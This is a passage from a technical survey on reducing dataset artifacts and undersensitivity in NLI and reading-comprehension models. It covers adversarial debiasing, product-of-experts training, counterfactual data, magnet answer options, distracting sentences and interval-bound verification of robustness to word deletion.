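Belinkov and colleagues wanted an objective that no hypothesis-only shortcut could satisfy. They chose the probability of the premise $P$ given the hypothesis $H$ and the label $y$. Nobody can compute this directly over all possible sentences, but Bayes' rule rewrites it:

$$\log p(P \mid H, y) = \log p(y \mid P, H) + \log p(P \mid H) - \log p(y \mid H)$$

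They treat the middle term on the right as a constant, on the assumption that premise and hypothesis are independent when the label is unknown. This is a rough approximation for SNLI, where each hypothesis describes the same scene as its premise. What remains is the usual log-likelihood minus a term for how well the hypothesis alone predicts the label:

$$\log p(y \mid P, H) - \alpha \log p(y \mid H)$$

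The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The subtracted term can affect the main model only through parameters that both terms share. The researchers used InferSent, a recurrent NLI model in which an encoder turns each sentence into a vector and a classifier compares the premise and hypothesis vectors. They attached a second classifier, the adversary, to the hypothesis vector alone and trained it to predict the label. A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary passes the vector on unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back. Each update therefore improves the adversary while changing the encoder so that the adversary does worse.

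With strong enough settings, this training raised accuracy on the toy test set from 50% to 100%. On real data the gains were small. The researchers trained on SNLI and tested on 12 other test sets. Accuracy rose on nine of them, by less than two points on eight of those. The researchers chose the settings separately for each test set, using labelled development data from the same source, so a user would need some of that data to expect similar gains. Accuracy on the ordinary SNLI test set fell by an average of 1.11 points.

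Accuracy also fell by 1.75 points on SNLI-hard, the subset that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, and by 4.21 points with stronger settings. This is a bad sign, since a model that had learned to use the premise should do better there. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that the subset may still contain artifacts. In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) offer another explanation, that the adversary removes information the task requires. The word "sleeping" predicts contradiction in SNLI, but a model also has to know that the hypothesis mentions sleeping to compare it with the premise.

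Belinkov and colleagues tried a variant without a separate adversary. They replaced some premises with premises from other pairs and penalised the hypothesis encoder when the model still predicted the original label. This raised accuracy on only five of the 12 test sets, though by 31 points on one of them, and lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI by an average of 11.19 points. Part of the problem is that a neutral pair often stays neutral when its premise changes, so the method sometimes penalises a correct answer.

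### Did the adversary remove anything?

In a companion paper, *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) checked whether the encoder still carried the artifacts after adversarial training. They froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its hypothesis vectors. The new classifier did almost as well as a hypothesis-only model trained normally. The adversary had performed poorly during training, so the encoder had learned to defeat that particular classifier while keeping most of the information.

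Some of this information doesn't depend on the encoder's training. A classifier on top of an encoder with random weights still reached 63.26%. The pretrained word vectors fed to the encoder already distinguish "sleeping" from "outdoors", and adversarial training did not update them.

An encoder that can fool one adversary may find it harder to fool twenty. Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, trained $n$ adversaries at once, with the objective

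$$\min_{\text{encoder, classifier}}\ \max_{\text{adversaries}}\ \sum \Big[(1-\lambda)\,L(y, \hat{y}) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y, \hat{y}_{a_i})\Big]$$

Here $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, $\hat{y}$ is the main model's prediction and $\hat{y}_{a_i}$ is that of the $i$-th adversary. After training, they froze the encoder, trained 20 new classifiers on the hypothesis vectors and reported the best accuracy. With 2,048-dimensional vectors, the best accuracy was 66% after ordinary training, 62% after training with one adversary and 53% after training with twenty. Accuracy fell further with smaller vectors. With 256 dimensions, five adversaries lowered it from 65% to 42%.

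All of these classifiers were linear. When Stacey and colleagues trained a small non-linear network on 512-dimensional vectors produced by training against five linear adversaries, it recovered the label 66% of the time, compared with 44% for a linear classifier. Non-linear adversaries helped, but a non-linear classifier still reached 60%. The researchers argue that if a classifier cannot relearn the bias from the vectors, a model that uses that kind of classifier will not be influenced by the bias. This argument does not cover models with more powerful classifiers.

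Accuracy on SNLI-hard rose by 1.6 points with twenty adversaries, which is statistically significant, and by 1.1 points with one, which is not. The average gain over 13 test sets was 2.5 points, but two of them, with gains of 12.2 and 13.5 points, account for about 80% of the total. The average gain on the other eleven was about 0.6 points. Adding adversaries made the bias harder to extract, but there is only weak evidence that it makes a model generally better at NLI.

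### A product of experts

Three groups working at about the same time changed the loss but not the encoder. They paired the main model with a partial-input model during training and discarded the partial-input model afterwards. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, trained the partial-input model first and then froze it, as did He and colleagues. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained both models together but stopped the partial-input model's loss from changing the main model.

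Let $b_k$ be the probability that the hypothesis-only model gives to label $k$, and $p_k$ the probability from the main model. The product of experts multiplies them and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{b_k\, p_k}{\sum_j b_j\, p_j}$$

Training minimises $-\log \hat{p}_y$, where $\hat{p}_y$ is the combined prediction's probability for the right label $y$. The gradient of this loss with respect to the main model's logit $z_k$ is $\hat{p}_k - 1$ for the right label and $\hat{p}_k$ for each of the others. Ordinary training uses the same formulas with the main model's own probability $p_k$ in place of $\hat{p}_k$. So if the combined prediction already gives the right label a probability near 1, the example barely changes the main model.

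One SNLI pair has the premise "A dog runs through the woods near a cottage" and the hypothesis "The dog is sleeping on the ground". The correct label is contradiction, and a hypothesis-only model predicts it. That model might give contradiction a probability of 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each. The main model, early in training, might give 0.40 to contradiction, 0.35 to neutral and 0.25 to entailment. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label gives 0.36, 0.0175 and 0.0125, which add up to 0.39. Dividing 0.36 by 0.39 gives contradiction a combined probability of about 0.92. The gradient for the contradiction logit is then about −0.08, compared with −0.60 in ordinary training.

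Suppose instead that the premise is "A dog is napping by a fence" and the hypothesis is just "The dog is sleeping". The right label is now entailment. If both models give the same probabilities as before, the combined probability of entailment is only 0.03. The table compares how strongly each kind of training raises the right label's logit on these pairs, and on a contradiction whose hypothesis gives no clue.

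| Pair | Right label | Hypothesis-only probability of the right label | Upward push, ordinary training | Upward push, product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running dog, "sleeping" | Contradiction | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Hypothesis gives no clue | Contradiction | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Napping dog, "sleeping" | Entailment | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.97 |

The product thus reduces the weight of examples that fit the artifact and increases the weight of counterexamples. In the napping dog example, the downward push on contradiction is 0.92 instead of 0.40.

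Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also tried a simpler loss, the debiased focal loss, which only plays examples down:

$$-\,(1 - b_y)^{\gamma} \log p_y$$

They used $\gamma = 2$ throughout, which reduces the loss on the running dog example to 1% of its normal size and the loss on the napping dog example to about 90%.

Deleting the easy examples works much worse than using a product of experts. When He et al. removed every training pair that a hypothesis-only model classified correctly, BERT, a pretrained transformer, scored 71.2% on the SNLI test set, down from 90.8%. It scored 89.8% with the product of experts.

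### When the product overcorrects

Clark and colleagues derive the product from an assumption. Let $x^b$ be the part of the input that carries the bias and $x^{-b}$ everything else. If the two are independent given the label $c$, then

$$p(c \mid x) \propto p(c \mid x^{-b})\,\frac{p(c \mid x^b)}{p(c)}$$

The partial-input model supplies $p(c \mid x^b)$, which leaves the main model to supply $p(c \mid x^{-b})$, the judgement without the bias. But the assumption behind this split often fails. To test the effect, researchers added to MultiNLI hypotheses an artificial token that usually indicated the label, and a marker that showed whether the token was reliable. The partial-input model received only the token. The main model also received the marker, and on pairs with an unreliable token it learned to cancel out the partial-input model's prediction. This biased it against the label that the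 token indicated, to which it gave an average probability of 22.5% in tests, compared with the 33% expected from a model that ignored the token.

Their remedy, the learned-mixin, lets the main model decide for each input how far to trust the partial-input model:

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\log p + g(x)\log b\big)$$

The model learns the non-negative function $g(x)$ along with everything else. On the artificial data, $g(x)$ fell to zero where the token was unreliable, and the label the token indicated got 34.5%. On test data with random tokens, accuracy was 63.23% with no correction, 71.85% with the plain product, and 75.75% with $g(x)$.

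This extra freedom lets the main model set $g(x)$ to zero everywhere and learn the bias itself, which happened in some experiments. Clark and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the entropy of $\mathrm{softmax}(g(x)\log b)$ to keep the partial-input model's contribution far from uniform. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, had rewarded entropy in the main model's output.

The penalty improved results in visual question answering. In the VQA-CP dataset, the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and test. For "What sport" questions, the most common answer is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in test. When the partial-input model was given only the question type, the plain product raised accuracy only from 39.18% to 39.93%. The learned-mixin reached 48.69% without the penalty and 52.05% with it. The researchers had no suitable development data and tuned the penalty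 on the test set, so the 52.05% figure is optimistic.

### Gains, losses and what SNLI-hard measures

The next table compares gains on tests designed to counter a known bias with changes on ordinary data. Two rows use a partial-input model. In the SQuAD rows, the biased model instead chooses the sentence that shares the most distinctive words with the question, and each test paragraph contains an added misleading sentence that shares such words. SQuAD scores are F1, and the others are accuracy in per cent.

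| Source and method | Test built against the bias | Before | After | Ordinary data, before | Ordinary data, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, product, BERT | FEVER, symmetric | 56.49 | 66.25 | 85.99 | 86.46 |
| Stacey and colleagues, product, InferSent | SNLI-hard | 65.7 | 69.9 | 83.3 | 79.4 |
| Clark and colleagues, product | SQuAD with misleading sentences | 42.54 | 47.17 | 80.61 | 78.63 |
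| Clark and colleagues, learned-mixin with penalty | SQuAD with misleading sentences | 42.54 | 51.84 | 80.61 | 75.94 |

We should expect some loss on ordinary data, because artifacts help there. He and colleagues add that the method effectively shrinks the training set, since the model learns almost nothing from examples with almost no gradient. In their experiments with a hypothesis-only partner, BERT lost 1.0 point on SNLI and 0.2 on MultiNLI, while ESIM, an older recurrent model, lost 1.7 and 3.1. Clark and colleagues would prefer a method that made the model solve the easy examples in some other way instead of skipping them, but they suspect this requires much finer control over how the model solves each one.

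The gain on SNLI-hard is hard to interpret because the artifacts in these pairs usually suggest a wrong label. A model can score higher by avoiding the labels they suggest, as the overcorrecting model did. The figures from Stacey and colleagues fit this explanation well. SNLI-hard makes up about a third of the SNLI test set, so if accuracy rose by 4.2 points on that third and fell by 3.9 points overall, it must have fallen by about eight points on the easy pairs. Some of that drop could be expected when a model gives up a shortcut, but a model that had learned to compare the sentences properly should still get most easy pairs right.

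The symmetric FEVER test doesn't have this weakness. FEVER is a fact-verification dataset, and its symmetric version pairs each claim with different pieces of evidence so that every claim appears with each label. A model that relies on a word in the claim will therefore get one pair right and the other wrong. The gain of almost ten points, with no drop on the ordinary development set, is the best sign in this group that a model learned to use the evidence more.

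Gains are smaller when the starting model is stronger. In experiments by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, product of experts raised SNLI-hard accuracy by 4.8 points for InferSent but only 1.6 for BERT. The debiased focal loss raised it by 4.1 points for InferSent and 2.5 for BERT.

Reweighting also fails, whichever model is used, when a meaningless cue gives the correct label in every training pair. He and colleagues added the name of a label to the start of each hypothesis. The name was correct in a chosen share of the training pairs and random in the test set. When it was correct in 90% of the training pairs, standard models lost about 20 points, while the product lost at most about five. When it was correct in all of them, every method did no better than guessing, because no training pair was left from which to learn the task.

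### Softening the targets

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, objected that earlier methods lowered accuracy on ordinary data. A test set built against one bias covers a narrow range of examples, so higher accuracy there is weak evidence of better understanding if accuracy falls elsewhere. They proposed confidence regularisation to keep every training example contributing to what the model learns.

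The method first trains an ordinary model, the teacher, on the whole dataset. It then softens the teacher's probabilities $t_k$ according to $b_y$, the probability that a separate biased model gives to the right label:

$$s_k = \frac{t_k^{\,1-b_y}}{\sum_j t_j^{\,1-b_y}}$$

The main model learns to reproduce $s$ instead of the original label. Suppose the teacher gives the running-dog pair 0.90 for contradiction, 0.06 for neutral and 0.04 for entailment. With $b_y = 0.90$, the exponent is 0.10 and the targets become about 0.40, 0.31 and 0.29. Contradiction is still the top label, but training no longer rewards high confidence in it. If the hypothesis gives no clue and $b_y$ is one third, the target for contradiction is about 0.78.

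Like Feng and colleagues' entropy term, this method teaches the model to be less confident, but it does so on complete, valid inputs whose labels are not in doubt. Anyone who reads both sentences about the running dog can see that they contradict each other, so a target of 0.40 is a poor estimate of how likely that label is to be right. The softened targets are meant to weaken a shortcut rather than to make the model well calibrated.

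Utama and colleagues report that confidence regularisation improves results on HANS by seven points and leaves accuracy on ordinary data unchanged, which makes it attractive in practice. HANS is a test set in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor", but models trained on MultiNLI tend to predict entailment whenever the words match. However, HANS tests whether models rely on word overlap, not whether they ignore the premise.

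### Changing the data

Another option is to change the data so that the shortcut no longer works. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to edit existing examples so that a different label applied, without making unnecessary changes. For NLI, workers edited one sentence and left the other alone. For example, a worker could change the dog premise so that the dog is lying asleep in the woods, which would turn "The dog is sleeping on the ground" from a contradiction into an entailment. When the same hypothesis appears with different labels, a model can't tell which label is correct from the hypothesis alone.

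Models trained on only the original examples or only the edited ones did badly on the other set. Training on both gave nearly the best results on each. This shows that the models learned something new from the edits, but the edited test examples came from the same process as the edited training examples.

Results on other datasets were mixed, and Joshi and He (2022) studied why in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. They found that editing highlights features that matter, but only those the workers thought to change. A model can come to rely on these and neglect other features that are just as valid. For example, if workers usually turn an entailment into a contradiction by adding a negation, the model learns a lot about negation and little about numbers or places. Joshi and He also found that the edits can strengthen existing spurious correlations,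 so the workers' editing habits can become artifacts too.

Minimal edits are also useful for testing models. Ho and colleagues describe contrast sets, for which experts slightly edited the context of examples from ten datasets to change the answer. Model scores dropped sharply.

In multiple-choice reading comprehension, the shortcut can lie in the answer options. Lin, Zou and Ding (2021) studied this in *Using Adversarial Attacks to Reveal the Statistical Bias in Machine Reading Comprehension*, using RACE, a dataset of nearly 100,000 questions with four options each. The models they tested score each option separately and choose the one with the highest score. The researchers added 8,372 options from unrelated questions to 346 test questions and counted how often each one scored higher than all four real options. They call the ones that often did so magnet options. Options such as "all the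 above" did so about 80% of the time, and "The passage doesn't tell us the end of the story of the movie" did so about 34% of the time, although the passages had nothing to do with a movie.

They then replaced one wrong option in each question with a magnet. With "A, B and C" as the magnet, RoBERTa-large's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 29.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Magnets didn't affect the twenty people who answered a small sample of questions (90% correct without, 94% with). Before training on RACE, pretrained models also preferred some options, but different ones, so the later preferences came from that training.

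To remedy this, Lin and colleagues added a fifth option to every training question, drawn at random from the 400 strongest magnets. After this training, the base version of RoBERTa scored 72.3% on ordinary questions, slightly below the 73.8% it scored without it. When "A, B and C" was among the options, the training raised its accuracy from 16.6% to 72.5%. Models also chose the 600 next-strongest magnets much less often, although these had not been added to the training questions. Training with weaker magnets was less effective, much as entropy regularisation had been less effective with randomly shortened inputs.

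This training makes the models more robust to magnets, but it is less clear that they now read the passage more closely. Each of the 400 magnets appears many times in the training questions as a fifth option that is always wrong, so a model can learn to reject that kind of phrase regardless of the passage. Lin and colleagues did not run the better test of changing the passage so that a different one of the four original options became correct.

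### Bias inside the model, and bias the partial-input model misses

Most of these studies evaluate a model by its answers. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, for instance, report that their debiased models' predictions correlate less with those of the partial-input models. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) instead measured how easily a small classifier could extract a known bias from a model's internal representations. They found that the harder a method pushed a model towards unbiased predictions, the easier the bias was to extract.

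A model can stop using a feature without forgetting it. A model that cancels out the artifact, like the one that gave the indicated label 22.5%, has to recognise the artifact first. Training on a product of experts rewards the main model for correcting its partner's errors, so it could help the main model to represent clearly what the partner will predict. This explanation is plausible but not established. Whatever the cause, Mendelson and Belinkov's result counts against the idea that better scores on challenge sets come from replacing the artifact with sounder features.

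A stress test in the study by He and colleagues suggests that this training changes even a model's answers less than the challenge sets imply. The test appends "false is not true" to inputs, which adds a negation without changing the right label. Ordinary BERT almost stopped recognising entailment, with an F1 score of 2.4 out of 100 for that class. Training BERT in a product with a hypothesis-only partner raised this to only 7.3, although negation is one of the artifacts that such a partner learns. He and colleagues note that the odd phrase may also disturb models in other ways.

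The size of the original problem is also open to dispute. For *Partial-input Baselines Show That NLI Models Can Ignore Context, but They Don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) wrote 600 test examples with edited premises to see whether a RoBERTa model would abandon the label that the hypothesis alone suggests. They concluded that a model trained normally on data full of artifacts still learns to use the premise, which fits the earlier scores on SNLI-hard. If they are right, methods that give less weight to every example with a predictable hypothesis may waste many pairs from which the model would have learned properly.

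Partial-input models can also miss artifacts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built artificial datasets with trivial patterns that are visible only when both parts of the input are present. Suppose that half of the premises and half of the hypotheses end with an exclamation mark, and that the label is entailment whenever exactly one of the two does. A model that sees both sentences can then predict the label from the punctuation without understanding either sentence, but a model that sees only one of them cannot. In SNLI, a hypothesis-only model with access to a few trivial patterns in the premise solved 15% of the pairs that counted as hard.

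Word overlap is one such pattern, and it shows how much the choice of partner can matter. He and colleagues trained a simple attention-based model on MultiNLI and tested it on the HANS pairs that reuse the premise's words in a different order. Its F1 score for recognising non-entailment was 0.5 with ordinary training, 1.7 with a hypothesis-only partner, which cannot detect overlap, and 27.1 with a partner that used handcrafted overlap features. BERT gained a great deal from either partner on these pairs, but on the other two types of HANS pair it did clearly better with the overlap-feature partner than with the hypothesis-only one.

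## Training models to react when words are deleted or replaced, 2018 to 2020

Reweighting changes how much a model learns from each training example, but it doesn't add questions altered so that they no longer have an answer. From 2018 to 2020, several groups trained models on such questions, or trained them to follow a rule about how their confidence should change when words are removed. They wanted to reduce undersensitivity, a model's failure to react to a change that matters.

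The test that came out of this work compares two probabilities. Let $\hat{y}$ be the model's prediction for an input $x$, and let $x'$ be an altered version that should no longer get that answer. The model fails if

$$P(\hat{y} \mid x') > P(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

This test is lenient because a model can keep its prediction after the change without failing. A model would pass on the SNLI hypothesis that was reduced to "dancing", because it kept the same label with less confidence. It would fail on the question that was reduced to "Where did practice the Super ?", because it gave "Stanford University" a higher probability than it did with the full question.

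### Distracting sentences and unanswerable questions

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) had already shown what can go wrong when a model trains on altered text. It added a misleading sentence to the end of each SQuAD paragraph without changing the questions. The procedure, AddSent, replaces names and numbers in the question with similar ones, and some other words with their opposites. It then combines the altered question with an invented answer of the right type to form a statement. For the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", the added sentence could be "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881." The average F1 score of sixteen models fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. Human scores fell only from 92.6% to 89.2% when the added sentence was picked at random.

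Jia and Liang then retrained one of the models, a recurrent network called BiDAF, with such sentences in its training paragraphs. Its score on AddSent rose from 34.8% to 70.4%, and its score on ordinary questions hardly changed. Next they made two superficial changes to the test, putting the misleading sentence at the start of the paragraph and using different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" where the training data had "Jeff Dean". The retrained model scored only 39.2% on this version, compared with 34.3% for a model trained without misleading sentences. Jia and Liang inferred that the retrained model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

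A remedy followed from this diagnosis. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, inserted the misleading sentence at a random place and drew each fake answer from all SQuAD answers of the same type. They trained a stronger model on three versions of the data and compared F1 scores:

| Training data | Ordinary SQuAD | Sentence last | Sentence first | Random place | First, with new fake answers |
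|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent sentences | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With varied sentences | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

After training on varied sentences, the model did about equally well wherever the misleading sentence appeared. Most of the improvement came from random placement. Models trained with random placement but a fixed set of fake answers lost only about four points when the fake answers changed (from 77.37% to 73.65%). The misleading sentence in all of these tests was built from an altered copy of the question, so the results show that the model no longer relied on two particular cues, but not how it would handle other kinds of misleading text.

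*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) changed the questions instead, adding 53,775 unanswerable ones to SQuAD 1.1 to create SQuAD 2.0. Every question in SQuAD 1.1 has an answer in its paragraph, so a model only has to find the most closely related span and never has to check that the paragraph supports it. Crowd workers wrote the new questions to be relevant to the paragraph and to have a plausible wrong answer in it. For example, one paragraph says that some later conservation laws met little opposition, and the worker asked, "Which laws faced significant opposition?" Models can now respond that there is no answer, so maximum likelihood training has a target for these questions.

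The best model trained and tested on SQuAD 2.0 scored 66.3%, compared with 85.8% for the same architecture on SQuAD 1.1. People scored 89.5% on SQuAD 2.0, and a program that never answers scored 48.9%. About half of the models' wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible answers the workers had planned.

Rajpurkar and colleagues also tried making unanswerable questions automatically. When they used rules that swap entities, numbers and antonyms, the best model scored 89.6%, and when they paired questions with other paragraphs from the same article, it scored 83.0%. On the development set of human-written questions it managed 67.6%. Generated questions are evidently much easier to detect, which is a reason for caution about any method that trains and tests on automatic edits. The human-written questions are also more varied. In a sample of 100, 21 swapped an entity,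 number or date, 20 used an antonym, 9 added or removed a negation, and 24 simply asked for something the paragraph does not settle. (Another seven turned out to be answerable.)

### A guarantee against deletions

Feng and colleagues had searched for harmful deletions with beam search, which can miss some. A premise of $L$ words has about $2^L$ shortened versions, so nobody can check them all unless it is very short. Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions*, looked for a way to prove that no harmful deletion exists. Their specification is that the model must not become more confident in its prediction when any subset of words goes:

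$$P(\hat{y} \mid x') \le P(\hat{y} \mid x) \quad \text{for every shortened version } x'$$

One study deleted words from the premise and left the hypothesis unchanged. For one pair, the premise was "A little boy in a blue shirt holding a toy" and the hypothesis was "A boy dressed in blue holds a toy". The model gave entailment a probability of 86.4%, and deleting premise words raised this to 91.9%. For a fifth of the SNLI test set, at least 78% of the premise could be deleted without lowering the model's confidence.

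The proof uses interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper limit on each unit's value instead of a single number. These limits hold for every permitted input. IBP passes them through the network layer by layer to get an upper limit on the probability of the predicted label. If that limit is no higher than the probability for the full input, the specification holds for every permitted deletion.

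Welbl and colleagues used the decomposable attention model, a fairly small NLI network from 2016. It compares each word of one sentence with the words of the other, turns each comparison into a list of positive numbers, adds these up over the sentence and classifies the pair from the totals. This structure suits the method because every word's contribution is positive, so deleting words can only lower a total. If at least one word is deleted and at least one remains, the new total lies between the smallest single contribution and the full total minus that contribution.

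In an invented example, a premise has three words and the network computes two such totals, $a$ and $b$. The first word adds 0.9 to $a$ and 0.3 to $b$, and each of the other two adds 0.6 and 0.3, so the full totals are $a = 2.1$ and $b = 0.9$. After any deletion of one or two words, $a$ lies between 0.6 and 1.5, and $b$ between 0.3 and 0.6. Suppose there are only two labels, with a score of $a - 0.5b$ for entailment and zero for the other. The full premise then scores 1.65, which gives entailment a probability of 0.84. The highest score the limits allow after a deletion is $1.5 - 0.5 \times 0.3 = 1.35$, which gives 0.79. This is below 0.84, so one calculation shows that none of the six possible deletions can raise the probability of entailment.

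If the score is instead $a - 1.5b$, the full premise gives 0.75, a probability of 0.68, and the limits allow up to $1.5 - 1.5 \times 0.3 = 1.05$, a probability of 0.74. The proof fails even though the specification is true, since the highest probability that any of the six deletions produces is 0.65. The limits combined $a = 1.5$, which requires deleting one word, with $b = 0.3$, which requires deleting two. So IBP never certifies a false claim, but it fails to certify some true ones, and the limits get looser with every layer.

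In the real network, deleting a premise word also changes the attention weights on the remaining words. But the weights always add up to one, so the weighted average of the word vectors stays within the range of the individual vectors. This limits how far any set of deletions can move the average. Checking 300 SNLI pairs this way took three seconds, compared with two for ordinary predictions and 505 for beam search.

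The limit can also serve as a training signal. To the usual loss, Welbl and colleagues added a penalty on the amount by which the upper limit for the right label $y$ exceeds the model's probability for the full input:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; P_{\text{upper}}(y) - P(y \mid x)\bigr)$$

In the second example above, if entailment is the right label, the penalty is $0.74 - 0.68 = 0.06$. Training began with single deletions and narrow intervals and gradually moved on to deletions of any size.

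They compared this with two kinds of training that use concrete shortened premises. Data augmentation deletes random words and penalises any rise in confidence. Adversarial training does the same with the worst deletions that a search can find. They also included Feng and colleagues' entropy regularisation. In the table, "verified" is the percentage of test pairs where the model is right and IBP proves that the specification holds. "Survived search" is the percentage where the model is right and beam search finds no violation. This is an upper limit on the true figure, because a better search might find more violations.

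| Training | SNLI accuracy | SNLI verified | SNLI survived search | MultiNLI accuracy | MultiNLI verified | MultiNLI survived search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.22 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 60.00 | 7.77 | 8.77 |
| Data augmentation | 76.37 | 5.09 | 6.27 | 62.02 | 1.93 | 4.26 |
| Adversarial, beam search | 76.09 | 5.48 | 23.76 | 58.74 | 0.45 | 7.44 |
| Entropy regularisation | 77.32 | 5.82 | 6.28 | 60.74 | 8.83 | 9.47 |
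| Training on the IBP limit | 75.51 | 18.36 | 19.26 | 44.95 | 17.44 | 19.07 |

On SNLI, training on the limit raised the verified share from 2.8% to 18.4% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell by 15 points, to below the 52% to 54% that Gururangan and colleagues' simple classifier had reached from the hypotheses alone. The true loss of accuracy is larger than either comparison suggests, because Welbl and colleagues chose settings and stopping points for verified accuracy, which left even the standard model below the accuracy that the architecture's inventors had published.

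Entropy regularisation was the only other method that beat standard training on both datasets. The gains were small, but accuracy did not fall. Data augmentation helped on SNLI but hurt on MultiNLI, where premises are about six words longer on average, so random deletions cover a smaller share of the possible deletions.

The verified column partly measures how easy a model is to analyse. For SNLI inputs of at most 12 words, the researchers could check every deletion. The model trained adversarially, against beam search, was right and satisfied the specification on 31.90% of these inputs, but IBP could prove this for only 5.13%. For the model trained on the limit, the figures were 20.68% and 19.29%. The adversarially trained model therefore did better on these short inputs, despite its lower verified score. On MultiNLI, the model trained on the limit did better. At least 17.44% of its predictions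 were right and satisfied the specification, compared with at most 7.44% for the adversarially trained model.

Satisfying the specification is also weak evidence that a model uses the premise. A classifier that ignored the premise would satisfy the specification on every pair, since deleting premise words would never change its output. Such a classifier gets about 67% of the labels right on SNLI. The verified share could therefore rise because a model relies less on the premise, and the experiments do not rule this out.

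The rule also suits some labels better than others. Welbl and colleagues call the rule conservative and mention one exception, that removing qualifying words such as "somewhat" can justify more confidence. Neutral pairs seem to be a more common exception. A pair is neutral when the premise doesn't establish whether the hypothesis is true or false. A premise with fewer words usually establishes less, so a careful reader could become more confident in "neutral" as words are deleted.

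The proofs apply only to the decomposable attention model. Welbl and colleagues saw two obstacles to extending them to BERT: its many layers would make the limits looser, and it splits words into pieces, which complicates deleting a word. Other work on guarantees for text has mostly addressed the opposite fault, in which a model changes its prediction when it shouldn't. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) uses IBP to prove that a prediction stays the same when synonyms replace words or single characters change. *CERT-ED* (2024) certifies predictions against a limited number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of any kind. Such a certificate is useful against someone who disguises spam. But in NLI, changing one word can change the correct label, and a certificate that covers every one-word change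 would then guarantee undersensitivity.

### Swapping names and words in a question

Welbl took a different approach with another group in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020). They objected that shortened inputs usually look unnatural to a reader. It is unclear how a model should behave on such text or how to use it to improve the model, so they looked for complete questions that the paragraph does not answer.

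They made these questions by replacing either a named entity with another of the same type or a word with another of the same part of speech. For example, "Who patronized the monks in Italy?" becomes "Who patronized the monks in Las Vegas?" in the first case and "Who betrayed the monks in Italy?" in the second. They took the replacements from the Wikipedia paragraphs in SQuAD 2.0's training set, with about 5,100 entities per type and 2,300 words per part of speech. They left out classes such as determiners and prepositions, where a swap often changes little or breaks the grammar.

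The search for a harmful substitution proceeds as follows.

1. Start from a question that the model answers, and skip any for which it predicts that there is no answer.
2. Try a random selection of replacements, between 32 and 256 at each step.
3. Run the model on every altered question. Stop if one of them makes the original answer more probable than before.
4. Otherwise keep the five most promising questions and substitute again, up to a set number of rounds.

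Given a paragraph about how the Spanish captured Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo, BERT correctly answers "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?" with a probability of 0.98. When "Robert Oppenheimer" replaces "Fort Caroline" in the question, the model still answers "San Mateo", with a probability of 0.99.

BERT had trained on SQuAD 2.0, so it had seen tens of thousands of unanswerable questions. Even so, a single round of word substitutions with 32 candidates succeeded on more than 60% of questions, and larger searches reached 95%. Entity swaps succeeded on up to 54.7%. Some of these successes are not real errors, because a swap can leave the meaning unchanged or produce nonsense. Welbl and colleagues inspected 100 successful attacks of each kind:

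| Altered question | Entity swaps (%) | Word swaps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid: needs another answer, or has none | 84 | 51 |
| Has a syntax error | 6 | 10 |
| Makes no sense | 5 | 24 |
| Still has the same answer | 5 | 15 |

If these samples are representative, the search found a valid counterexample for about 46% of questions with entity swaps and about 48% with word swaps. These figures are much closer to each other than the raw rates are. Both are probably too low, since the search stopped at its first success and the researchers often found several successes for the same question.

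The model was already less confident on the questions where the search succeeded. It gave its original answer an average probability of 72.9% on these, compared with 83.8% on the others, and its answers were less often exactly right. "What" questions made up 56.4% of the questions where the search failed, but 42.1% of those where it succeeded. For a "where" question, the model can look for a place, and the paragraph may mention only one. "What" doesn't narrow the answer in this way, so the model probably has to use more of the question. RoBERTa had a lower error rate than BERT under the same search, at 34.5%.

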